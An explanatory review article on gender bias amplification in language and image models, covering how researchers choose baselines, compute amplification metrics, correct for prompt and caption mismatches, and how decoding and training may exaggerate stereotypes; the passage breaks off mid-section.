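# Subtle Gender Bias Amplification in Language Models: Do Stereotypes in Training Text Reappear in Answers to Neutral Prompts?

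## What does it mean for a model to amplify a gender stereotype?

A language model amplifies gender bias when it tends to associate a gender with a job, trait or role more strongly than a chosen baseline does. The baseline may be the model's training text, official labour statistics, or the answers people give. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of human writing, in which an engineer is more often "he" and a homemaker more often "she". Researchers already know that models pick up such patterns. It is harder to tell whether the patterns reappear when a prompt doesn't mention gender, and whether they are stronger than in the training text.

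### From text to chatbot

A language model is first trained to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did come next a little more probable. If "he" follows "the engineer said that" more often than "she" does, a model that predicts well has to give "he" the higher probability, even though nobody teaches it anything about gender as such. A model that has had only this kind of training is a base model, and the text it learned from is its pre-training text.

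*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The institute then trained them on another 100 billion tokens of selected material on mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by a batch of long documents.

A base model can only continue text, which makes it a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) reports that OLMo 3's collection holds about 2.1 million such pairs. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and becomes more likely to give answers like the better one. OLMo 3 then goes through reinforcement learning,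 which rewards answers that a program can check. Each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one, and could add a gender association, weaken one or leave it unchanged. The institute published the data and the model from each stage, which commercial developers seldom do, so researchers studying where bias comes from often use OLMo models.

### Why a neutral prompt still forces a choice

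A neutral prompt neither states nor asks for anyone's gender. In a typical example, from *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening and setting of a story, including the full name of a main character with a given job. The request does not mention gender, but most full names suggest one. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) had a base model continue unfinished sentences such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...". The continuation tends to need a pronoun eventually. Once the model writes "he", that word becomes part of the text it is continuing, and the rest of the story usually keeps the same pronoun.

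A model can avoid choosing a gender by using "they" or writing in the first person. Even when the prompt stated a person's gender, 15.9% of the stories that Gadhia and colleagues requested were in the first person with no gendered pronouns. Thaler and colleagues discarded texts that had no gendered words or had words of both genders, so their percentages describe the split among answers with words of only one gender, not how often a model leaves gender open.

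Some prompts are only borderline neutral. In the prompt that left gender out, Gadhia and colleagues told the model to fill in missing details, and listed name, gender and ethnicity as examples. This comes close to asking for a gender, and it pushes a model that might otherwise have written "they" towards "he" or "she".

*Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-generated animal stories, explains that researchers favour stories because fiction can expose assumptions that stay hidden in narrower tasks, such as reviewing job applications. But a text without characters can also convey gender through its adjectives. In *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter!* (2022), Borchers, Gala and colleagues had OpenAI's older model GPT-3 write job advertisements, one of which began "Handsome carpenter with an eye for detail needed".

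### Gendered wording

"Handsome" is easy to recognize as gendered. Most gendered wording is much harder to notice because it consists of ordinary words linked to gender only by stereotype. The standard study, *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011), draws on earlier research into stereotypes to compile two lists of such words. One has 42 entries about achievement and dominance, such as "ambitious", "competitive", "decisive", "independent", "leader" and "superior". The other has 40 entries about care and cooperation, such as "compassionate", "cooperative", "loyal", "supportive", "understanding" and "warm". Gaucher and colleagues call the words masculine and feminine, but the more common terms are agentic and communal.

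Many entries are stems, so "compet-" matches "competitive", "competition" and "competent". Stems make counting easy but a little crude. For example, the communal stem "respon-" also matches "responsibilities", a standard heading in job advertisements.

The researchers used these lists to score 493 advertisements from Canada's two leading job sites. Agentic words, including those about competing and leading, made up 0.97% of the text in advertisements for male-dominated jobs, such as plumber and engineer, and 0.70% in those for female-dominated jobs, such as nurse and bookkeeper. That gap is less than one word in a 300-word advertisement. In a second sample of 3,640 advertisements for student placements at the University of Waterloo, the figures were 1.12% and 0.91%. Communal words showed no reliable difference between male- and female-dominated jobs in either sample.

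Gaucher and colleagues then tested whether wording affects readers. They wrote an agentic and a communal version of an advertisement for each of six jobs. For nursing, the agentic version offered "superior medical treatment", while the communal version described a commitment to patients' needs. Readers of the agentic versions guessed that 43% of the people in the job were women, compared with 49% for the communal versions.

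In the next experiment, 63 women rated the appeal of the jobs on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the agentic versions 4.16 on average and the communal versions 4.50. The 33 men rated the agentic versions higher, though not by enough to rule out chance. In a final experiment, 118 women each read one of two advertisements for an estate agent. The agentic version was rated 3.86 and the communal version 4.34. Women who read the agentic version felt just as able to do the job but were less sure that they would fit in, which explained part of the drop in appeal.

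After each advertisement in the first two experiments, the researchers asked what had shaped the reader's impression. Nobody mentioned the wording.

These results can't be applied directly to real advertisements, where around 1% of the words are gendered, compared with about 7% to 8% in the test versions. The experiments show that heavily gendered wording can lower women's interest and that readers don't notice it, but they don't show how much harm a real advertisement does. The participants were also students giving ratings, which is different from deciding whether to apply.

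The pattern in real advertisements has held up better. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis of nearly a million listings that found the same pattern. It also uses the 2011 lists to test whether such wording shifts the scores that models give to job candidates.

A gender bias of a fraction of a percent is invisible in any single text, and measuring it takes hundreds or thousands of texts. A language model trained on trillions of tokens has more than enough data to learn a bias that small, but a user who reads one answer will almost certainly not notice it.

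### Reproduction, amplification and dampening

Suppose that 70% of the gendered mentions of engineers in a model's training text are male. If the model makes 70% of its engineers men when given neutral prompts, it reproduces the pattern. If it makes 85% of them men, it amplifies the pattern, and if it makes 55% of them men, it dampens it. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of work by English learners, gives the usual general definition, which is that amplification occurs when the gaps between groups in a model's predictions exceed those in the training data. Researchers have several formulas to quantify this comparison.

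In all three cases, the model still writes about more male engineers than female ones. A model that dampens a stereotype shows a weaker one than the yardstick does, but that stereotype may still be strong. A model that reproduces the gender imbalance of a very lopsided text is just as lopsided as the text.

Whether a model amplifies a stereotype depends on what its output is compared with. The US labour figures that Gaucher and colleagues used put women at 11% of engineers in 2007, so men were 89%. The model that makes 85% of its engineers men is slightly below that figure. But if people asked to rate the job placed it at 75% male, the same model would exaggerate their stereotype.

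| Yardstick | Engineers who are men | Verdict on a model that writes 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Training text (invented figure) | 70% | Amplification |
| US labour statistics, 2007 | 89% | Dampening |
| Human ratings (invented figure) | 75% | Amplification |

Whether an output exaggerates a stereotype or understates it depends on the baseline, and real baselines disagree. Thaler and colleagues searched Dolma, the pre-training text of an earlier OLMo model, for sentences that mention one of 220 occupations together with a gendered word. Female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 of the occupations, and for most jobs women's share was lower than their share of the US workforce. A model that matched Dolma's proportions exactly would not amplify stereotypes relative to its training text, but it would make carpentry look more male than it is. It would also produce too few female nurses, which weakens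 the stereotype of nursing as women's work relative to the labour statistics.

Human ratings of jobs are a third standard for comparison. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) expected training text to follow what people believe about jobs more closely than it follows employment records. They gave four chatbots ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. These are not neutral prompts, since the pronoun supplies a gender. When the pronoun was female, the models were 6.8 times as likely to pick the stereotypically female job, and when it was male, they were 3.4 times as likely to pick the stereotypically male one. The choices matched human ratings better than they matched job statistics but were more lopsided than either, so these old models amplified the stereotypes by both standards.

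The right baseline depends on the question. To find out how training changed a pattern, researchers have to compare the model's output with its training text. Labour statistics show whether the model represents the workforce accurately, and human answers show whether it is more stereotyped than its users.

All three comparisons have problems. A chatbot has learned from several collections of text, and even one collection can favor women by one measure and men by another. Gadhia and colleagues found 7.7% more female than male words in OLMo 3's instruction-tuning collection, yet most of the occupations in it appeared mainly with men. Job titles also do not always match official categories, and the same researchers had to compare "entrepreneur" with a census group called "Managers, all other". For human ratings, both Kotek and colleagues and Chen and colleagues relied on a set that Kennison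 and Trofe published in 2003, and opinions may have changed since then. A rating of how male a job seems is also not quite the same as what people would write if given the prompt themselves.

### Level and ordering

The example so far has only one job. With several jobs, two things can change separately: how often women appear overall (the level) and which jobs have more women than others (the ordering).

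In a hypothetical text, women are 10% of carpenters, 40% of doctors and 85% of nurses, while in a model's output they are 30%, 70% and 98%. The share of women is higher in all three jobs, but carpenters are still the most male group and nurses the most female. Compared with the text, the model weakens the link between men and carpentry, amplifies the link between women and nursing, and changes doctors from mostly men to mostly women. No single label describes all three changes, and an average over the jobs would hide the differences between them.

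Chen and colleagues found this combination in practice. They had ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, each write 75 stories for each of 106 occupations. Women were typically between 65% and a little over 80% of the main characters. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, and men in only 5. The median occupation was 47% male in the labour statistics and 56.5% male in the human ratings. The overall share of women in the stories was therefore far higher than either the statistics or the ratings would suggest.

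To compare the ordering of jobs, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which checks for every pair of jobs whether two rankings put the same one higher. A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 no relation and −1 a reversed order. Tau ranged from 0.34 to 0.66 between the models and the labour statistics, and from 0.46 to 0.74 between the models and the human ratings. All ten models were closer to the ratings. For GPT-4o the difference was slight (0.57 against 0.54), so the finding rests more on its consistency across models than on its size. The stories had shifted towards women, but their ordering of jobs was closer to the stereotype than to the actual workforce.

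The newer OLMo 3 shows the same split. Gadhia and colleagues collected stories from its 7-billion-parameter version after each stage of training and compared the odds of a female character, meaning the number of women for every man. The odds were 2.3 times those of the base model after instruction tuning and 3.1 times by the end of training. Differences between jobs remained large. Across all stages combined, the odds that a secretary was a woman were about eight times those for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of those for an artist.

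## How is amplification calculated, and when does the number mislead?

Researchers first measured amplification in image recognition, where the comparison is simpler than in text. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained one program to name the activity in a photograph and the person doing it, and another to list the objects in a photograph and the person's gender. They counted how often each activity or object went with men in the training pictures, then in the labels the programs gave to new pictures. They assumed the new pictures had the same mix of people and activities as the training pictures, so they attributed any difference between the two counts to the programs.

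In the training pictures, men were 33% of the people cooking. In the program's labels they were 16%.

### The first measure

For each activity and gender, Zhao and colleagues calculated a bias score, which is just that gender's share of the pictures:

b(activity, gender) = pictures pairing the activity with that gender ÷ pictures pairing the activity with either gender

Cooking had a score of 0.67 for women. A score above 0.5 means that the activity leans towards that gender. To get the amplification, the researchers took the gender that each activity leaned towards in training, subtracted the training score from the score in the program's labels, and averaged over all activities:

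mean amplification = average of (b in the output − b in the training data)

Average amplification was 5.0 percentage points for 212 activities and 3.6 for 66 objects. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, but some shifted a lot, such as "serving", which went from 40% men to 12%. Amplification was larger where one gender made up more than 70% of the training pictures, averaging 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects.

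### Adding a direction

The 2017 measure can get the sign wrong. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) gives an example from the same object data. Men were 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so the measure treated the oven as a male object. But men were about 71% of the people in the whole collection, so ovens went with women more than most objects did. The program then lowered men's share of the people pictured with ovens by 10 points. This strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the measure counted it as dampening.

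The measure also combines two errors. Men were 70% of the people with keyboards in the training data and 83% in the program's labels. The program might have labelled people as men because a keyboard was present, or labelled a keyboard as present because the person was a man. Wang and Russakovsky measured these errors separately. Among pictures that contained a keyboard, the program labelled 78% of the people as men, when the true figure was 70%. Among pictures of men, it detected keyboards less often than it should have. The problem was therefore in how the program predicted gender, and collecting more pictures of men without keyboards would have been the wrong fix.

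Their own measure deals with both faults:

BiasAmp = 1/(|A| × |T|) × Σ [ y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ) ]

- A is the set of groups, here women and men, and |A| is how many there are.
- T is the set of tasks, meaning the objects, activities or jobs, and |T| is how many there are.
- Σ means that the calculation adds up the bracket for every pair of a group a and a task t.
- y is 1 if a and t occur together in the training data more often than chance would predict, that is, if P(a and t) > P(a) × P(t). Otherwise it is 0.
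- Δ is the change between the training data and the model's output.

There are two versions of Δ, one for each direction. If the task is known and the model supplies the gender, then

Δ = P(model assigns gender a, given task t) − P(gender a, given task t, in the data)

If the gender is known and the model supplies the task, then

Δ = P(model assigns task t, given gender a) − P(task t, given gender a, in the data)

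The switch y sets the sign, so a rise counts as amplification if a pair is more common than chance would predict, and a fall counts if it is rarer. The first version of Δ applies to a neutral prompt that names a job and lets the model choose the gender, while the second applies to a prompt that describes a woman and asks for a suitable job.

Wang and Russakovsky also showed how much a shift in the overall share labelled as men can inflate the result. On the test pictures, the 2017 measure gave an amplification of 0.040 for objects. The program had labelled 75.6% of the people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When the researchers adjusted the cut-off for "man" to correct the overall share, the amplification fell to 0.001. Nearly all of it had come from labelling slightly too many people as men, rather than from exaggerating the link between men and particular objects.

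Retraining the same model from a different random start can also change its amplification a lot, even though its accuracy hardly changes, so a single run is weak evidence. Wang and Russakovsky recommend confidence intervals, which 25 of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed left out.

### Measures that test what a program can guess

All of the formulas so far count pairs of labels, so they miss links that involve unlabelled features. *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) gives the example of a collection in which exactly half of the cooking pictures show women. Most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men don't, but hairnets aren't labelled. A model may learn to guess "woman" whenever it sees a hairnet in a kitchen. Wang and Russakovsky's formula would still give zero, because gender and cooking are balanced in the labels, which leaves no link between them to amplify.

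DPA, short for Directional Predictability Amplification, replaces the counting with a guessing test. The researchers train a second program, called an attacker, to guess gender from the task. They do this once with the true gender labels and once with the labels that the model predicted. If the attacker does better on the model's labels, the model has made gender more predictable from the task than it was in the data. With D for the attacker's score on the data and M for its score on the model's predictions, the measure is

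DPA = (M − D) / (M + D)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means the model dampens the bias. Swapping gender and task measures amplification in the other direction. Before comparing the true labels with the model's, the researchers randomly flip some of the true ones so that both sets contain the same share of errors. Otherwise the model's ordinary mistakes would make its labels harder to guess and hide some of the bias.

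Dividing by M + D makes models easier to compare, but it also gives the same increase a higher score when D is small. A rise from 0 to 0.05 gives the maximum score of 1, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives about 0.03. Tokas and colleagues consider this an advantage because they find it more worrying when a model introduces bias into unbiased data. However, a high DPA doesn't imply a strong bias, so it makes sense to report D and M alongside it.

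In text, counting how often each gender appears with each object is not enough, because sentences with the same gender and object can mean different things. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) gives the example of "He has a ball" and "He does not have a ball". The paper's measure for image captions hides the gendered words and has the attacker predict the person's gender from the rest of the sentence. The researchers tested it on human captions in which men and women appeared equally often with each object, but with different verbs. With beds, for example, 30 of the 50 male captions used a form of "lay" and 20 a form of "sit", and the female captions had the reverse. As the researchers widened the split from 30:20 to 45:5, the new measure's bias score rose from 0.64 to 0.89, while DPA and the directional measure stayed at 0.50, the value for no bias.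 Detecting gendered wording requires a measure of this kind, because a text can have balanced pronouns and still describe men and women differently.

### Comparing generated text with training text

Most studies of generated text use a simpler method, calculating women's share for each occupation in the training text and in the output, then summarizing the differences. Thaler and colleagues used three summaries: the average change in women's share, the average distance from a reference split, and the correlation between the two sets of shares.

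The average change is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose one job goes from 30% women in the training text to 20% in the output, and another goes from 70% to 80%. Both stereotypes have grown by 10 points, but the changes in women's share are −10 and +10, so the average is zero. Thaler and colleagues interpret a positive average as amplification, which is correct only for jobs that lean towards women. For a male-dominated job, a rise in women's share means a weaker stereotype.

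Measuring the distance from an even split avoids this. Both jobs start 20 points away from 50% and end 30 points away, so the average distance grows by 10 points. The sign-corrected change, which Wang and Russakovsky's formula gives for this example, is also 10 points. The first job leans towards men, so its fall of 10 points counts as +10.

These two agree here because the overall share of women stays at 50%. They can disagree when that share changes, as it does with the carpenters, doctors and nurses from the previous section. If the three jobs are equally common in the training text, women's overall share is 45%, so doctors, at 40%, lean slightly towards men.

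| Job | Women in training text | Women in output | Change in women's share | Change in distance from 50% | Sign-corrected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenters | 10% | 30% | +20 | −20 | −20 |
| Doctors | 40% | 70% | +30 | +10 | −30 |
| Nurses | 85% | 98% | +13 | +13 | +13 |
| Average | 45% | 66% | +21 | +1 | −12 |

The same output shows strong amplification, almost none, or clear dampening, depending on the column. Much of this disagreement comes from the results for doctors. Their gender split ends up further from even than it started, but in the opposite direction, so a measure of distance from an even split increases even though the old stereotype has gone.

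Correlation instead measures whether the jobs keep their relative positions. It is 0.98 in this three-job example and exactly 1 in the two-job one, but it would also be 1 if the two jobs had moved closer together, to 40% and 60%. Correlation doesn't change when every job gains the same number of points, or when every gap stretches or shrinks by the same factor, so a high correlation shows that a pattern has survived, not that it has grown. The slope of a line fitted to the data is a more useful measure of growth. It is 1.5 for the two jobs, whose gap grew from 40 to 60 points, and about 0.9 for the three, whose gaps shrank a little overall.

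Separate results for male- and female-dominated jobs also help, because they can't cancel each other out. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports them for image generators, measuring distance from an even split against labour statistics. It also reports relative changes, such as a model called Gen-4 exaggerating the US figures by 43.8%. Relative changes look larger than changes in points. If the distance grows from 20 to 30 points, the increase is 10 points, or 50%.

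Researchers using any of these formulas must choose a baseline. Wang and Russakovsky note that a sentence with a gap in it has no right answer, unlike a labelled photograph. They used a version of BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, to complete sentences about occupations, and scored the same outputs against several baselines. When the model supplied the pronoun, amplification was 0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against counts from English Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text, and negative against US labour statistics.

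### The engineers that only seemed to be amplified

Even with a sensible formula, comparing a model's outputs with its training data can mislead if the prompts differ from that data in a way that affects gender. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examines this problem in Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text descriptions and was trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images.

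The researchers chose 62 occupations and four neutral prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 pictures for each combination. They also drew 500 random training pictures per occupation, all with captions that mentioned the job. Software classified the perceived gender of each person, and the researchers dropped pictures classified with less than 90% confidence. They measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even gender split than the training pictures, leaving out any occupation that switched from mostly one gender to mostly the other.

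On average, the model seemed to amplify the bias by 12.6 points. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones.

But the training captions often stated the person's gender, and the prompts never did. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions did not, which is the same share that the model produced. The 25% figure combines both groups, but a neutral prompt resembles only the captions that don't mention gender.

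The groups differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male mechanics. Across all occupations, captions used female words more often in occupations where women were rarer, with a correlation of −0.46. Counting every caption therefore makes male-dominated jobs look more balanced than they are in the captions that resemble the prompts.

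Removing the captions with gendered words lowered the average amplification from 12.6 to 8.7 points. Choosing the captions worded most like the prompts lowered it to 6.8 on its own. This second step helped with differences other than gender. For example, random captions with the word "president" included the heads of companies and associations, while the model mostly drew heads of state. Both steps together lowered amplification to 4.4 points. When the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification was minimal.

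Better-matched captions removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The remainder was 1.1 points for the prompt "A photo of the face of" but 8.7 for "A portrait photo of". Some of it may be real amplification, or the matching may still have been imperfect. In either case, the model still shows a woman only one time in ten when asked for an engineer.

### Why text has the same problem

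This mismatch is harder to remove in text. Seshadri and colleagues could drop the captions that mentioned gender and still use the photographs to count men and women. A sentence with no gendered words can't be counted this way, so every sentence that Thaler and colleagues counted in Dolma contained a gendered word, while their prompts contained none.

Some of those sentences will be like "She was the first female engineer at the firm", where the writer mentions her gender because it is unusual. Others will be like "The engineer said that he was late", where the pronoun is there only because English grammar requires one. A neutral prompt is much more like the second sentence. If sentences like the first are common enough, the count will show a higher share of women than ordinary sentences do, and a model that has learned the ordinary sentences accurately will seem to amplify bias. Thaler and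 colleagues found slight amplification in their base model, and this mismatch could explain it, but their data don't show whether it does.

Counting gendered words that share a sentence with an occupation also picks up words that refer to other people. "The surgeon operated on her" adds a female word to the total for "surgeon", although "her" refers to the patient.

A matched comparison would start with training passages that mention a job before a name, a pronoun or a word like "female" reveals the worker's gender. Researchers would then record the first word that reveals gender and check that this word refers to the worker. They would keep passages that never reveal the worker's gender as a separate group. The passages should also be of the same type as the prompt, since a news report about a particular president is a poor match for a request to invent one.

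The closest equivalent of using the captions as prompts would be to cut such passages off just before the gendered word, have the base model continue them, and compare the word it produces with the original. The model may have memorized some passages, so it would be safer to use text from the same sources that was not in the training set. The texts from each later stage of a chatbot's training would need their own comparison.

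Comparisons between training stages have the same problem to a lesser degree. Thaler and colleagues gave their base model unfinished sentences and the later models questions, because the base model could not answer questions coherently. Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model the opening of a story and asked the later models to write one. Part of any difference between the stages could come from the change in prompt format.

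### Texts and people that the counts leave out

Discarding answers without a clear gender can make very different models look the same. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about engineers, using "they" in 90, "he" in 9 and "she" in 1. Once the neutral stories are discarded, 90% of the remaining engineers are men. A model that uses "he" in 90 stories and "she" in 10 gets the same figure, though it produces ten times as many male engineers.

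Answers that start out neutral usually stay neutral, too. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, looked at what six open models wrote after using "they" for one person, and only 1.5% of the continuations stated a gender. Leaving neutral answers out therefore discards real information about the model's behavior. Reporting the shares of male, female and neutral answers would fix this with little extra work.

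Pronouns are also an imperfect sign of gender, because many first-person stories contain no gendered pronouns and those that appear can refer to a minor character. Gadhia and colleagues instead had another language model, Flan-T5, read each story and label its subject as male, female or neither. They checked it on stories whose prompts had stated a gender. The label was correct for 90.5%, "neither" for 4.0% and the wrong gender for 5.5%. Errors of that size matter little when a job is split almost evenly, but they can badly distort the count when nearly everyone in the job is the same gender. If 1% of the carpenters in a model's stories were women and the classifier mislabelled 5.5% of the men, most of the "women" it counted would be men.

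Word lists with only male and female entries exclude everyone else. According to the survey *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), 68% of studies of bias across languages used only male and female terms, and 17% included non-binary people. Some researchers removed test sentences with gender-neutral pronouns when they adapted a benchmark to another language. Some measures, such as the *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), also cover "they" and newer pronouns. The choice of pronouns also affects the amplification figure. In Wang and Russakovsky's test with BERT, the result fell from 0.137 to 0.091 when the baseline changed from an even split between "he" and "she" to an even split between "he", "she" and "they", even though the model's output stayed the same.

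The length of the list seems to matter less. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) reports that cutting a list of 94 gendered word pairs to 7 common ones lowered the scores and made a couple of results statistically insignificant, but the effects were small with either list.

### The wording of the test

Many tests use templates, which are fixed sentences with a gap for the job or trait. Small changes to a template can change the results greatly. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reports a test in which a model linked 67% of positive traits and 71% of negative traits to men when the template was "[person] was [trait]", but only 6% and 3% when it was "[person] can be described as [trait]".

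Templates can also exaggerate bias compared with normal writing. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022) compared the two in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was about three times as large after short templates such as "The [job] said that" as after natural sentences, probably because a short template gives the model little context besides the job title.

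Gao and Kreiss tested whether models respond differently when a prompt looks like a test of gender bias. They described people by physical attributes, such as long hair or a moustache, and varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. For most of the models, these changes moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another. Mentioning gender usually had the larger effect. "They" became more likely and "he" less likely, so a test that mentions gender can make a model look more neutral than it is in ordinary use. The researchers point out that the model doesn't have to detect the test for this to happen, since texts about gender bias use different pronouns from other texts.

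Gao and Kreiss found larger shifts when they counted the pronouns the models wrote than when they compared the underlying probabilities. If "he" drops from slightly more likely than "she" to slightly less likely, the probabilities hardly change, but the written answer can change from "he" to "she". Probabilities are better for detecting a small tendency, and counts are closer to what users see.

Results from multiple-choice tests can also depend on the order of the answer options. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of how models associate places with gender, found that changing this order affected the results more than its other changes to the prompt did. GPT-4 was the most consistent of the models tested.

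Gao and Kreiss reworded the prompts of two published benchmarks to make gender a more obvious subject. The bias scores shifted significantly, and some reversed. They recommend using many different prompts and reporting the range of results. Thaler and colleagues partly did this, using 23 sentence openings and four settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Prompt type and settings explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share, so their results were fairly consistent across those openings. But all 23 were short sentences about a worker, and none asked for a story or a job advertisement.

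## Why would a model exaggerate what it was trained on?

The way base models learn gives them no reason to exaggerate. Suppose that after a certain phrase about an engineer, the training text continues with "he" 60% of the time and "she" 40%. Each time, the training procedure gives the model a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gives "he" the probability p and "she" the rest, then

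average penalty = −0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.673, when p is exactly 0.6, so a model that learned perfectly would reproduce the 60/40 split. When p is 0.85, the average penalty rises to 0.856, because the penalty is large whenever the next word is "she".

Some reported amplification comes only from comparing a model's output with the wrong training text, as Seshadri and colleagues found with image captions. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the rest, but much of the evidence comes from classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) rather than language models.

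### Choosing the next word

A language model produces probabilities, and a separate step called decoding turns them into text. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely word. If the model gives "he" a 60% probability and "she" 40% when referring to an engineer, greedy decoding writes "he" every time. The 60/40 split becomes 100/0, even if the model's probabilities match its training text exactly.

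Chatbots usually draw words at random instead, with a setting called temperature (T) that controls how strongly the draw favors likely words:

new probability of a word = p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all possible words)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favor more likely words, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

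At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing 0.36 by their sum, 0.52, gives 69% for "he". At 0.7 the same calculation gives 64%.

| "He" in the model's probabilities | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 69% | 100% |
| 75% | 83% | 90% | 100% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the share of women in the bottom row falls from one in ten to about one in eighty. An even split stays even at any temperature.

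The table assumes that a single choice between "he" and "she" settles the gender. When a model chooses among names instead, a low temperature can favor the less likely gender, because it favors the most likely single word. Suppose a model gives three male names 20% each and one female name 40%. The male names have 60% of the probability in total, but greedy decoding picks the female name every time, and at a temperature of 0.5 the female name gets 57%.

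This is arithmetic, so it applies to any language model. Its effect in practice depends on the model and the prompt, and Thaler and colleagues found little effect in OLMo.

Classifiers have the same problem as greedy decoding, because they normally give only their best guess. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) derived a formula for the size of the effect in a simple case with two categories. Suppose one category covers 75% of cases. If the two are so similar that their averages are half a standard deviation apart, the most accurate classifier picks the common category about 99% of the time. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, it picks that category 79% of the time. In real data on drug use, where the larger category covered 78% of cases, a classifier of this kind chose it for about 90%.

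Correcting this would make the classifier less accurate, because the common category is the better guess when the evidence is poor. But a story about an invented engineer has no right answer, so a language model can sometimes write "she" without becoming less accurate.

### Clues that are easy to pick up

The probabilities themselves can also be too lopsided. The most careful experiments on how learning affects amplification used image classifiers. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) took collections of small pictures, such as clothes, and randomly divided the types of object into a "positive" and a "negative" class. They then inverted some of the pictures, like photographic negatives. Inversion has nothing to do with what a picture shows, so this created an artificial bias, and they controlled its strength by choosing what share of each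 class to invert. In one version, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones.

The classifiers had to name the class. The researchers used Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure to check whether the answers depended on inversion more than the true classes did. The answers did whenever the bias was partial, and amplification generally grew with the bias until the bias was close to its maximum. There was no amplification when inversion and class were unrelated, or when inversion completely determined the class, because the dependence could not get any stronger.

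When the researchers varied the classifier's capacity, for example by changing its depth from 8 to 110 layers, amplification was lowest at a medium capacity and higher at smaller and larger ones. They suggest that a small classifier struggles to recognize the objects and relies instead on whether the image is inverted, which is easier to detect, while a large one can recognize both and uses inversion to become more confident. Accuracy kept improving with depth, so the most accurate classifiers were not the ones that amplified least.

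Amplification also changed during training. It was strongest early on, when the classifiers quickly became good at pictures that fitted the bias but did very badly on those that didn't. It fell as they learned to recognize the objects, then rose slightly at the end. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the classifier had to detect inversion and the objects formed the groups, the classifiers dampened the bias early in training instead of amplifying it.

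A test of this explanation used blended pairs of photographs, one showing the class and the other the group. The classifiers dampened the bias when the class photograph was easier to see, and amplified it only when the group photograph was clearly more visible. Amplification therefore seems to occur mainly when the group is easier to recognize than the class.

In a story, the job title could work like the inverted picture. It is easy to read and partly predicts the character's gender, while other evidence is subtle or, with a neutral prompt, absent. If language models learn similarly, they may rely too much on job titles. But Hall and colleagues tested only two-class image classifiers and left language models to future work.

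Their measure also counts only the classifier's best guess for each picture. Suppose 80% of the pictures that aren't inverted are positive, and the classifier can't make out the objects. Its best guess is "positive" for all of them, so 80% becomes 100% even if its internal probability is exactly 0.8. Some of the amplification may therefore come from always picking the likeliest answer, as greedy decoding does, rather than from errors in the probabilities.

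A classifier is overconfident if, for example, it is right less than 90% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 90%. Among the larger classifiers, overconfidence and amplification rose together, though the overall relationship was weak. If a language model is overconfident about gender, its probabilities are already too lopsided, and sampling at a temperature of 1 won't correct them.

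### Weak clues that add up

Leino and colleagues found another way learning can go wrong. A simple classifier gives each clue a weight and adds up the weighted clues. When training examples are scarce, gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting the weights, tends to give weak clues too much weight. One such clue has little effect, but many pointing the same way can have a large combined effect.

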